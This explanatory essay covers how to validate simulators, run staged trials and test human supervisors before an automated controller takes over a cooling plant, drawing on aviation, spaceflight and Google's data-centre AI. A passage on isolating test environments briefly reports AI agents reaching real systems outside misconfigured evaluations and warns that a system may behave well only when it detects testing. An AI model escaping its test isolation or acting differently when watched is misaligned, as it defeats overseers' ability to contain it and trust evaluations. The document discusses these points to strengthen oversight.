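The owner compares the simulator's predictions with measured runs to find out how far to trust it. Engineers put the electric heaters in the real hall, switch off a chiller and record the temperature every ten seconds. They repeat this with different heat loads and outdoor temperatures. The supplier uses some of the runs to set the simulator's parameters, such as how fast the hall warms, and then predicts the others without having seen them. Only these held-back runs test the simulator, because the supplier can adjust it until it matches data they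 already have.

Each run also needs repeating, because the real hall won't behave exactly the same way twice. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues, at Daimler Truck and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, write that in automated driving both track tests and simulations involve uncertainty, so comparing them properly takes several runs. Where data are too scarce for that, they propose a preliminary plausibility check.

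*Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Andersson and Tingberg, 2024) describes how Volvo Cars checked one of its simulators. The engineers ran the same driving software in a real car and in the simulator, in three situations: a stationary vehicle ahead, a vehicle cutting in, and a vehicle ahead changing lanes to reveal a stopped one. They staged each situation five times on a test track, using a soft dummy car as the obstacle, and kept the runs that went to plan.

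Fei and colleagues compared the recordings using the correlation coefficient, which measures whether the simulated and real values rise and fall together, with 1 as a perfect match. They also used the relative error, which measures the typical gap between the values as a percentage of the real value. They count an error below 10% as excellent and one above 30% as poor. Most correlations were above 0.9, and the error in the car's speed was below 10% in every run. Acceleration was harder to reproduce, with errors mostly between 15% and 30%.

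In one track run with the hidden stopped vehicle, the simulation's error reached 44% for distance and 37% for acceleration. When the engineers compared the simulation with the average of the track runs, the distance error for that situation was only 14%, which counts as good. An owner who sees only the average would not learn that one track run in four differed greatly from the simulation. Fei and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to poor results on the track, but the real system will also sometimes perform poorly in use.

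The study also provides little evidence about the car's sensors. The simulator reported objects perfectly once they came into range, and the engineers set that range to match what the real car had detected on the track. This was reasonable because they wanted to compare how the car reacts after it detects an object, but the comparison can't show whether the simulator predicts when the car will detect it.

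The same two measures could mislead the owner of the computer hall. Suppose the real hall warms from 22 °C to 27.4 °C after a chiller fails, and the simulated hall follows the same curve but is always 2 °C cooler. The correlation is 1, and the relative error is about 8%, which rates as "excellent". Yet the controller passes in the simulator, where the temperature peaks at 25.4 °C, and fails in the real hall. The owner should compare the simulated and real values of the quantities in the acceptance criteria, which here are the peak temperature and the time spent above 25 °C.

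Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend going further and comparing the verdicts. Suppose the owner has 40 pairs of simulated and real runs:

| | Passes in the real hall | Fails in the real hall |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes in the simulator** | 30 | 2 |
| **Fails in the simulator** | 3 | 5 |

The verdicts agree in 35 of the 40 pairs (87.5%), but the simulator missed two of the seven real runs in which the controller failed. The review suggests reporting both kinds of disagreement and separating routine cases from those near the limit. A small timing error can change the verdict on a car that only just brakes in time, while a big improvement in the simulated camera images may not affect the verdict. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured more than one kind of difference, such as differences in the images and in the car's behavior, and those studies did not necessarily show that one caused the other.

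More simulated days can't fix an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the controller would fail in the real hall on one in 500 of the days it passes in the simulator. It could then pass 2,995 simulated days, or three million, and still fail on about two real days in a thousand, twice what the contract allows. To show that such disagreements are rarer than one in 500, the owner would need about 1,500 real runs under the zero-failure rule, all of which agreed with the simulator. A second simulator may not help, because it could share the same wrong assumption.

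A safety margin is more practical. If the simulated peak was never more than 0.6 °C below the real one in the held-back runs, the owner can require simulated peaks to stay at or below 26.4 °C instead of 27 °C. The margin will reject some controllers that would have stayed within the 27 °C limit in the real hall. It also works only for conditions similar to those in the measured runs. If every run took place in spring, the error could be larger in August.

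### An international standard for simulators

In June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted global rules for automated vehicles. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, manufacturers must show that their vehicles are at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", using evidence from simulation, closed tracks and real roads. Regulators therefore need a way to decide whether they can rely on a manufacturer's simulator at all.

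The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a method for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* (5 November 2026) describes it as the first international standard for this purpose. The method covers how the simulator performs, how its makers developed it, and how people use it.

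A simulator that accurately predicts how the hall warms after a chiller fails may be useless for judging whether a new planner saves electricity. The cooling plant's owner would want to see a comparison of the simulator's predictions with measured runs, a record of every change to the simulator since those runs, and a list of the acceptance criteria the supplier plans to test with it.

The standard can support an application for approval under the UN rules but doesn't replace their requirements. It was written for road vehicles, though its principles are meant to apply to ships and aircraft too. The praise in the Highways News report comes from a co-leader of the project and from a self-driving company that contributed to it, so it is not independent evidence that the method works. The method's success will depend on whether tests in qualified simulators lead to the same conclusions as real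 tests.

### Real hardware, and a controller tested in orbit

Software that runs well on a developer's computer can fail on the machine where it will be used. Suppose the cooling controller takes ten seconds to make a plan on a computer in the supplier's office but four minutes on the small industrial computer at the plant. By the time it acts, its readings are four minutes old, and the hall could have warmed by 2 °C. Engineers can find this fault by connecting the real control computer to a simulated hall.

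A simulator must respond to the control software's commands as well as supply it with data. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, point out that engineers often test spacecraft software by feeding it recorded data, which can show how fast the software runs but leaves out how its commands would affect later readings. In their framework, the simulator receives each command, calculates how the spacecraft would move and sends back new readings.

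The framework adds real equipment in stages. Engineers first test the controller on a simple simulator and then on a more detailed one. Next they run it on the flight processor and connect flight hardware, such as the board that controls the spacecraft's orientation. They can also have robot arms or drones copy the spacecraft's movements in a laboratory. Arms never follow commands perfectly, and an error of centimeters in the laboratory can correspond to meters in space, so these tests show whether the controller can handle noisy measurements. The last stage is a flight.

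Hobbs and colleagues applied most of these stages to a small satellite's controller, a neural network that had learned by trial and error in simulation. It had to point a sensor in a chosen direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of tests on the simple simulator, ten with the flight processor and eight with the control board. They skipped the robot arms because the controller did no sensing of its own.

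The tests with the flight processor showed that the controller issued commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the software miscalculated the directions the satellite should turn to. Both problems would otherwise have gone into orbit, where there are few chances to test.

In orbit, the controller turned the sensor away from its target as the Sun approached, then kept it outside the forbidden zone. For most of the flight, the satellite's orientation differed from the simulations by less than 5 degrees. The largest differences came just after big turns, while the satellite was settling.

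The engineers compared the ground tests with the satellite's behavior in orbit after the flight, using its actual starting position and movement, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand. This is a good way to check a simulator, and the result is encouraging, but it is narrower than the team's conclusion that ground tests can accurately predict behavior in orbit. Hobbs and colleagues themselves say that tests before a flight are mainly useful for showing trends and the range of performance to expect. They hadn't yet tested the hardware with deliberately broken sensors or actuators, so the evidence is strongest for a satellite on which everything works.

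### What 28 days of shadow operation show

In shadow operation, the cooling controller receives live readings from the hall and makes a decision every five minutes, but the engineer runs the plant and the decisions only go into a log. At 288 decisions a day, the log contains 8,064 after 28 days. Suppose reviewers find nothing wrong with any of them.

These 8,064 decisions aren't independent trials, because they were made five minutes apart. If the controller forecasts the next hour's heat each time, consecutive forecasts share 55 of their 60 minutes. Counting days instead leaves only 28 trials, all in one month's weather, which is far short of the 2,995 that the owner needs. The supplier may want to count every decision as a successful trial, but even that would only support a failure probability below about one in 2,700 per decision, which allows a faulty decision every nine days or so.

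A bigger problem, which more days would not solve, is that the hall never responded to the controller, because the engineer was cooling it. Suppose each of the controller's plans would leave the hall 0.1 °C warmer than the engineer's plan. In shadow operation, her plan removes the difference every five minutes, so all 8,064 decisions look almost perfect. If the controller were in charge and never corrected the error, the hall would warm by 1.2 °C an hour and go from 22 °C to 27 °C in just over four hours. The controller might well detect the warming and plan more cooling. It might also overcorrect and send the temperature into swings. The owner can't tell from the log which would happen.

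Shadow operation can also make a good controller look bad. Many controllers add up past errors, so their corrections grow the longer an error lasts. Suppose one of these is set to 21.5 °C while the engineer holds the hall at 22 °C. Its commands for more cooling have no effect, so they keep increasing, and within hours it may be signalling every chiller to run at full power. If it had been controlling the chillers, it would have scaled back its commands as the hall approached 21.5 °C.

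The log also contains only the situations that the engineer allowed to arise. If she is good at her job, the hall may stay between 21 and 23 °C all month. The log then contains thousands of decisions made in that range and none made at 25 °C, where a bad decision matters most.

Tests of driverless cars on recorded data also lack feedback. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which these tests and tests with feedback gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

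However, shadow operation is a good test of anything that the controller's actions don't affect. The heat from the computers depends on their workload and hardly at all on who sets the pumps, so the owner can compare every forecast with the heat that the computers gave off. This tests the sensor filter and the forecast on real readings, including those affected by drifting probes and odd computing jobs that nobody thought to simulate. A month of continuous shadow operation also shows whether the software crashes or misses its five-minute deadline.

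The most useful log entries may be those where the controller and the shift engineer disagree. Suppose they choose substantially different plans 400 times. Other engineers can review these cases without knowing which plan came from the controller, since the shift engineer will sometimes be wrong. The supplier can also run both plans in the simulator, starting from the conditions recorded at each disagreement. This tests the hall's response only in simulation, so the result is only as good as the simulator.

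The engineer shouldn't see the controller's plans during this trial. If she does, she may start copying them, and her agreement will no longer be an independent check.

### From advice to direct control at Google

In an advice trial, the engineer sees each plan and decides whether to enter it. The real hall now responds to the controller's plans, but only to those she enters. Suppose six of the 288 plans a day are faulty and she rejects five of them. An owner who looks only at the hall's temperature will see the effect of one faulty plan a day instead of six, so the controller will seem more reliable than it is. The owner therefore needs a record of every plan the engineer rejected or changed, and why.

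Having the controller advise the engineer instead of acting directly also adds a delay. If she takes two minutes to read a plan and enter it, the hall can warm by 1 °C before the plan takes effect. Her judgment can make the controller look better than it is, but in an emergency the delay can make it look worse.

Google first used AI to advise on cooling in its data centers, then let it control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the earlier system, which Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind developed in 2016 to recommend ways to save energy on cooling. Data center managers decided whether to follow each recommendation. This cut the energy used for cooling by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The saving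 depended on both the system and the managers, so on its own it could not show what the system would do without them.

In August 2018, Google announced that the system was directly controlling the cooling at several data centers. Its cycle was the same as the hypothetical controller's. According to Cooling Post, every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and chose the actions that would use the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints. A control system at the data center checked these actions before carrying them out.

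The algorithm managed the cooling under the supervision of the data center's operators, according to the announcement quoted by ITOps Times, although MIT Technology Review wrote that it was doing so "all by itself". There were also eight safety mechanisms. The system's success is therefore evidence for the algorithm, local checks and operators together, and an owner who copied only the algorithm could not expect the same results.

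Direct control reduced energy use by 12% at first and by about 30% after nine months, according to Google's own figures in *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*, a report reposted by MacSurfer. The 40% saving for advice and the 30% saving for direct control may have different baselines, so they don't show that direct control did worse. The figures also don't measure how often the safety mechanisms or the operators had to step in, which an owner deciding whether to hand over control would need to know more than the energy savings.

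Google expected further gains as the system gathered more training data, which suggests that the controller was changing during the nine months in which its results improved from 12% to 30%. If so, its record in the first month was partly that of a different controller. The owner of the computer hall could avoid this problem by freezing the software during each trial and treating a retrained version as a new system. The UN rules for automated vehicles are stricter and prohibit self-modifying AI, according to Mondaq's summary of their key requirements.

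### Supervised autonomy and narrow limits

People don't trust a system that has had little testing, and they won't test it much until they trust it. Hobbs and colleagues call this the trust gap. Owners face it before any trial of direct control, and they can overcome it by limiting the damage the system could do during the trial.

Suppose the cooling is exactly enough to keep the hall at 22 °C, and the owner lets the controller reduce it by no more than 10%. The hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute with no cooling, so with 10% too little it warms by only 0.05 °C a minute, and the 5 °C margin lasts 100 minutes instead of ten. This gives the controller about 20 decisions in which to correct a mistake instead of one, and the engineer doesn't have to respond immediately. A separate device has to enforce the limit, because a faulty controller might fail to apply its own.

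The owner can also limit when the controller acts, for example to nights when the outdoor air is below 15 °C and a spare chiller is ready. But each limit that makes the trial safer also makes it less informative. A controller that may only adjust the cooling by 10% never has to decide when to start a second chiller, so even a month without errors would not show the owner how it makes that decision in the real hall.

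The limits therefore have to widen in steps, each with its own trial and approval. It helps to widen one limit at a time. If the owner allows daytime running and chiller starts in the same week and the hall then reaches 26 °C, it will be hard to tell which change caused it.

With supervised autonomy, the controller sends its own commands while the engineer watches and takes over if necessary. Her interventions are hard to interpret. If she takes over four times in 28 days and the hall never passes 25 °C, the controller may have been about to overheat the hall each time, or she may have been nervous. If the owner counts only the days when the hall got too warm, the controller will look better the more quickly she steps in.

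The supplier can start the simulator from the conditions recorded just before each intervention and let the controller carry on. If the simulated hall goes above 26.4 °C, the limit that allows for the simulator's error, the owner should count that day as a failure. If it doesn't, the intervention is still worth studying, because either the controller behaves in ways that alarm a competent engineer or the engineer needs to know more about the controller.

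The supervisor may also be more attentive during a trial than afterward. In a four-week trial with the supplier's staff in the building, everyone expects trouble. A year later, the same supervisor may be looking after three halls on her own. The trial shows only that the arrangement works when the supervisor is alert, so the owner can't assume it will work as well once she is busy.

### The test environment needs its own acceptance check

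All these results also depend on the equipment and software used to run the trial. Before trusting them, the owner can test a controller with a known fault, such as one that never starts the second chiller, and see whether it fails the trial. If it passes, the other passes are very little evidence that those controllers work. The tester should repeat this with several faults, including one that only just breaks the limit.

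Testers should also compare each emulator with the device it imitates, which could have exposed the missing map in Boeing's Starliner emulator. They should make routine checks too, such as confirming that the software under test is the version the supplier will install.

The test environment also has to be isolated from the outside world. In shadow operation, the controller's decisions are supposed to go only into a log, but the controller may still have a working connection to the chillers. If a tester feeds it false readings to simulate an emergency, it could send real commands to the plant. A setting in the controller's own software that turns off its commands is weak protection, because the tester is checking that same software. It is safer to let the controller read from the probes but give it no connection to the machines. Before the trial, the engineers should have it issue a harmless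 command and confirm that the command doesn't reach them. They should repeat this check after every change to the network.

AI agents are harder to isolate because they often need tools, accounts and network connections to do their work. In 2026 misconfigured evaluations let AI agents reach real systems outside the tests, as Anthropic disclosed in July about its own models. An organization that tests agents should therefore check the isolation before each series of runs, and have people or software outside the test environment that can detect a breach and stop the run. The agent's accounts should also have no permissions on any real system, in case the isolation fails.

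Isolation can make a test less realistic. A customer service agent tested with ten invented customers and no internet access may behave differently with a million real customers. Test results are also weaker evidence if the system can tell a test from real use, because it may behave well only when tested.

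## What a supervisor has to understand

An owner who lets the cooling controller run under supervision relies on the shift engineer as a safety measure, just like the backup chiller. The owner knows the backup is supposed to stop any temperature rise within three minutes. But the owner may have only a job title and a training certificate to judge the engineer by, and neither shows what she could do if the controller failed.

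A supervisor understands a system well enough if she can:

1. predict its next action in ordinary conditions,
2. recognize when it departs from what she expected,
3. say in which conditions it stops being reliable, and
4. choose an intervention and carry it out in time.

Suppose a big computing job is due to start at 3 p.m. on a warm day. The engineer should expect the controller to start a second chiller shortly before three, and she should notice if it doesn't. If the controller's forecasts are poor when two big jobs overlap, she should know this and watch more closely on those days. And if the hall begins to warm, she should know which chiller to start by hand and how to keep the controller from switching it off again.

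The supervisor needs to know that the controller will switch off a chiller she has started by hand. She could trust the controller, like its screen, have completed the supplier's course and feel sure that she understands it, and still not know this. She doesn't need to know how the forecast works.

### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this kind of work supervisory control. In his strictest definition, quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Supervisory control*, people program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer controls the process. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and hospitals. They noted that operators' decisions can have very serious consequences, and that to perform well, operators must absorb a lot of information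 quickly and draw complex inferences from it.

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five stages. The supervisor plans what the system should achieve, teaches it by giving it instructions, monitors it, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the result. At the cooling plant, the supplier and the owner may do the planning and teaching before the engineer sees the controller. She then has to monitor it against goals and limits that other people chose, and she may not know why they chose them. If nobody tells her that the controller lets the hall warm slightly at night to save electricity, she can't tell the warming from a fault.

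In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) adapted Sheridan's stages to AI agents that write software. They watched 19 experienced developers work with their usual agents for about 40 minutes, then asked each one to draw a diagram of how they supervised. The resulting framework has seven stages, including waiting for the agent, reviewing its work, fixing things by hand, and updating reusable instructions. The developers saw Sheridan's framework before drawing their diagrams, so the resemblance between the two frameworks is weak evidence that his stages apply to supervising these agents.

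Park and colleagues then applied their framework to developers' discussions on Reddit. One recurring difficulty was continuing to understand what the agents had done. Some developers coped by delegating part of the supervision to other agents. This can save a lot of reading, but the developer then needs to know which mistakes the supervising agent misses.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has less to do on ordinary days but still has to deal with unusual faults, with less practice than before.

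Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one tends to overcorrect and make it oscillate. After a year of watching the controller, the engineer may be closer to the inexperienced operator. If she takes over and the temperature starts to swing, she will have trouble telling whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her correction.

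She also needs to know what the plant is doing when she takes over. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer who is doing other work when an alarm sounds has had no such preparation. She can't watch the screen all night either, because even highly motivated people can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring her to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

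A working controller can also hide a fault. Suppose one chiller slowly loses capacity and the controller compensates by running the other harder. The hall stays at 22 °C for weeks, until the second chiller reaches its limit and the temperature suddenly climbs. An engineer who watches only the temperature will see nothing wrong until then. Bainbridge recommended that the automatic system also monitor for unusual changes in what it controls.

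She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is out of the question. She also knew of a plant where the operators, much like the night engineer who doesn't trust the cooling controller, switched to manual control at night unless managers were present, which at least kept them in practice.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how fast skills fade or how much practice prevents it. Later research supports part of the argument. In studies that Richard and colleagues reviewed, more automation improved routine performance and often reduced workload, but people were less aware of the situation and recovered less well when the automation failed.

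### Pilots who lost track of their automation

Airline pilots supervise a flight management system, a computer that can fly the aircraft along a route they have entered. It has many modes, settings that determine what it does and which targets it follows. Mode confusion is believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another. It is more likely when the system can change modes without a command, as this one does when it reaches a target altitude or has to keep the speed within safe limits.

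Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Of the respondents, 45% agreed that the flight computer still had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to reply, so this isn't a reliable figure for pilots in general, but the stories are informative. One crew reached the point where the aircraft should have begun its descent, but it stayed level. They eventually realized that air traffic control had changed their cruising altitude and they had not updated it in the computer. By then the aircraft had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path.

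Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots each fly a one-hour simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of flying with this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training for it. The researchers built the flight around situations that had caused trouble in their earlier studies and asked the pilots questions during quiet periods.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route, but 16 left out a necessary step when asked how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle (which sets engine power) pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Of the four who included this step, one didn't know why it was needed. Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway.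 Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display where the signal's indications had disappeared.

The pilots only described the abandoned takeoff, and some argued afterward that they could have held the throttles back by hand, so the study doesn't show how many would have failed in a real one. The slow reactions to the lost signal may also have been due more to the display than to the pilots, since a missing symbol is easy to overlook. But the pilots did much worse on unusual tasks than on routine ones, and experience narrowed that gap only a little. The experienced pilots did much better than the trainees on only three tasks. An engineer who handles every ordinary night well may still be unprepared when something unusual happens and the owner needs her.

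The pilots also seemed to overestimate their understanding. After the flight, one commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can stick to a few methods they know well, so ordinary flying never exposes the gaps. Some pilots knew the relevant facts but couldn't apply them in the situation. So neither an engineer's confidence nor a completed course is good evidence that she can supervise the controller.

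### Trust that matches the system

When people can't fully understand a system, how much they rely on it depends partly on how much they trust it. This can lead to what Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, call misuse, where people rely on a system when they shouldn't, or disuse, where they reject a system that could have done the job. *The more you know* (2019), a study of highly automated driving, describes calibrated trust as trust that exactly matches a system's capabilities and actual performance.

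But trust that is right on average can still be too high when the controller is most likely to fail. Suppose the cooling controller runs the hall correctly on 99% of ordinary days but on only 60% of days when a chiller is out for maintenance, and that one day in 20 is a maintenance day. It then succeeds on about 97% of days overall. An engineer who expects 97% reliability every day trusts the controller slightly too little on ordinary days, which does no harm, but far too much on maintenance days. To correct this, she needs to know which conditions make the controller unreliable, and a general impression of its record won't tell her that.

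Trust can also rise for reasons unrelated to performance. Lee and See point out that people respond to technology socially, and research cited by Richard and colleagues suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance if they only make an output seem more plausible. The controller might display "Starting chiller 2 to meet expected load" every time it starts that chiller. The engineer may find this reassuring, but the message would be the same if the forecast were wrong.

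### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic trim function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing added it because the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the air at a steep angle. MCAS worked only while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and depended on a sensor that measured this angle. Pilots could stop or reverse its movements with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

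According to the aviation magazine Flying, Boeing gave pilots no specific training on MCAS because it assumed they would recognize a malfunction as a runaway stabilizer. The existing procedure for that familiar fault was to disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing also assumed pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, act immediately to relieve the force on their controls, and follow the procedure from memory. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved the design. Largely because of them, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as a "major" hazard, a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".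 Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the engineers produced it by moving the stabilizer directly. They didn't simulate a false sensor reading, so the pilots had none of the other alerts that such a reading would set off.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Then MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight. The crew countered it each time, but only partly towards the end. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

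Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several of these movements, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off again and they flew the rest of the way with manual trim. The fault was survivable, but even this crew responded more slowly than Boeing had assumed.

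Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered that the flight manual include a description of the effects of a false sensor reading and an instruction to leave the switches in the cutout position. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar fault on 10 March 2019, and its crew seems to have chosen the right intervention but not managed to carry it through. The pilots discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold the nose up. About half a minute before impact, the flight data suggest, the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

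The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect the pilots' response. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for every alert a failure could trigger, that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond, and that aircraft show pilots more clearly which action to take first. The NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that its chairman stressed that it had not analyzed the accident pilots' actions. Its report therefore doesn't establish how much difference better training would have made.

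The simulator test had the same weakness as a component test with idealized inputs. It did not start with the false sensor reading, which would also have given the pilots a shaking control column and conflicting instruments to deal with. An owner who counts on the shift engineer to catch a fault should ask what else will be going wrong in the control room at that moment.

### When there isn't enough time

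Suppose the automatic backup at the cooling plant is out of service, the controller has crashed and the cooling has stopped. An alarm sounds when the hall reaches 25 °C. The hall is warming by 0.5 °C a minute, so it will reach 27 °C four minutes later. A well-trained engineer takes one minute to notice the alarm, three to work out what is wrong, and one to restore the cooling. After those five minutes, the hall is at 27.5 °C. She did nothing wrong, and knowing more would have helped only if it had made her faster.

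For her to prevent the failure, this has to hold:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act ≤ (27 − alarm temperature) ÷ 0.5

If the left side of the formula is five minutes, the alarm has to sound at 24.5 °C or below, or at 24.2 °C with the same allowance for probe error as the backup's monitor. Even that leaves no margin, and the owner will often take longer if five minutes is only her average, so she should use the times of a slow response in the formula.

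An alarm on the fault itself may be better. If a flow sensor warns the engineer as soon as the cooling stops, while the hall is still at 22 °C, she has ten minutes instead of four.

The engineer could also be instructed to start a spare chiller first and look for the cause afterward. She then needs two minutes, and the hall peaks at 26 °C. The chiller has to cool the hall by at least 0.25 °C a minute after that to meet the six-minute limit as well. Bainbridge thought that well-practiced responses like this could "buy time" if operators rehearsed them often on a realistic simulator and the designers had covered every category of failure. Covering every category is hard. If the cooling stopped because a pipe burst, for example, starting another chiller may pump more water onto the floor, so the engineer also has to know the exceptions to her instructions.

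Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown was usable only if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that take only seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of a failure were unacceptable, she thought the process shouldn't be built. Richard and colleagues cite studies of remote supervision in which the time available was consistently among the strongest predictors of how well people took over, and often mattered more than their experience.

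### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will make some of this compulsory. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much. A separate article requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

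These abilities overlap a good deal with the four at the start of this section. But Article 14 doesn't explicitly require a supervisor to be able to predict the system's next action, and it gives no method for judging whether she has enough time. The requirement for a safe state matters at the cooling plant because, if a stop button simply turned off the controller and the chillers, the temperature would reach 27 °C in ten minutes.

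The duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas listed in the Act, such as critical infrastructure and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as elevators. Whether the cooling controller would count as high-risk depends on what the hall is used for and whether the controller is a safety component.

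### Can anyone understand a learned system?

One objection to these requirements is that no supervisor can meet them. Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people must understand how an AI system makes its decisions to control it. But they also write that direct supervision is impossible because autonomous systems act faster than people can react and are often difficult to understand. If supervision requires full understanding, no one can competently supervise a controller with thousands of learned parameters.

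The reply is that a supervisor needs to understand only enough to make the decisions assigned to her. The shift engineer decides whether to leave the controller in charge or take over. For this she has to know what it normally does, which conditions it can't handle and how to run the chillers herself. She can learn all of that without knowing what any parameter does. The studies of pilots support this. The 16 pilots left out that the throttles move forward again below 64 knots unless the pilot disconnects the autothrottle, which takes one sentence to explain. It is just as easy to state that MCAS would act again after five seconds, although the Ethiopian accident shows that stating such facts may not be enough.

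The reply fails if the system changes while it is in use. Suppose the controller has always started a second chiller at 23 °C, and the engineer has learned to worry if it hasn't done so by 23.5 °C. After an update, it waits until 24 °C. She may take over when nothing is wrong. Or worse, she may get used to the higher temperature and stop treating a late start as a warning. The owner can retrain her after each update, but an AI agent with a memory can change its behavior without an update, so nobody knows that she needs retraining. Richard and colleagues describe a military system that keeps a running picture of the situation from one watch to the next. It passes on inferences and observations without marking which are which, so the officer who takes over can't tell how reliable the picture is. They conclude that supervisors' mental models need continuous updating as well as initial training.

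It also fails if nobody knows which conditions the system handles badly. Unless the supplier has found that forecasts are poor when two big jobs overlap, the engineer can't learn this, and the best she can do is recognize unfamiliar conditions and treat them as a reason to take over. This works for a new kind of computing job that she has heard about in advance, but not for an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings that looks normal on her screen.

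Some decisions require the supervising engineer to judge the system's reasoning. For example, she may be told to override any plan that is wrong, with five minutes before the next one arrives. Bainbridge called this kind of task impossible, because the owner installed the computer to make better decisions than the operator and then asked the operator to check them. The engineer can still judge whether a plan is acceptable, such as whether it leaves enough spare capacity to survive the loss of a chiller. The owner should assign her that decision and leave judging whether the plans are good to engineers who can study a month of them at a desk.

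## How to test whether supervisors understand the system

The shift engineer can now reasonably be expected to decide whether to leave the controller in charge or take over. The owner still has to find out whether she decides well. That takes a test in which the controller goes wrong and someone records what she does, much as the owner would test the backup chiller by disconnecting the controller.

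### Training records and questionnaires

A training record shows that the engineer attended a course. If the course ended with an exam, it also shows that she could recall some facts that day. But as Sarter and Woods found with pilots, that doesn't mean she can apply them.

A questionnaire measures how well supervisors think they understand the controller, and in Siu and colleagues' experiment, confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. If 19 of 20 engineers tick "I know when to take over", the owner learns that 19 feel ready, but not whether they are right.

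Questionnaires are more useful when given straight after a simulated fault. The engineer can say which display confused her and how busy she felt, and the tester can compare her account with the recording. An engineer who missed the fault and thought the run went well needs more help than one who knew something was wrong but couldn't find it.

### Asking what the controller will do next

The easiest real test to run uses only recordings. The tester picks moments from days the supervising engineer hasn't seen, shows her the screen as it was, and asks her what the controller will do at its next decision and what it should do. The tester compares her first answer with what the controller did, and her second with the answer other engineers agreed on beforehand.

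What the controller will do can differ from what it should do. If an operator has just started chiller 2 by hand, an engineer who understands the controller will predict that it is about to switch the chiller off, and will say that it shouldn't. An engineer who says the chiller should stay on, but doesn't predict the switch-off, understands how to cool a hall without understanding this controller.

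If the controller starts or stops a chiller at 12 of its 288 daily decisions, a supervisor who always answers "no change" will be right 96% of the time. The tester should therefore take about half the test moments from just before a change, and include some from conditions the controller handles badly, such as two big computing jobs overlapping.

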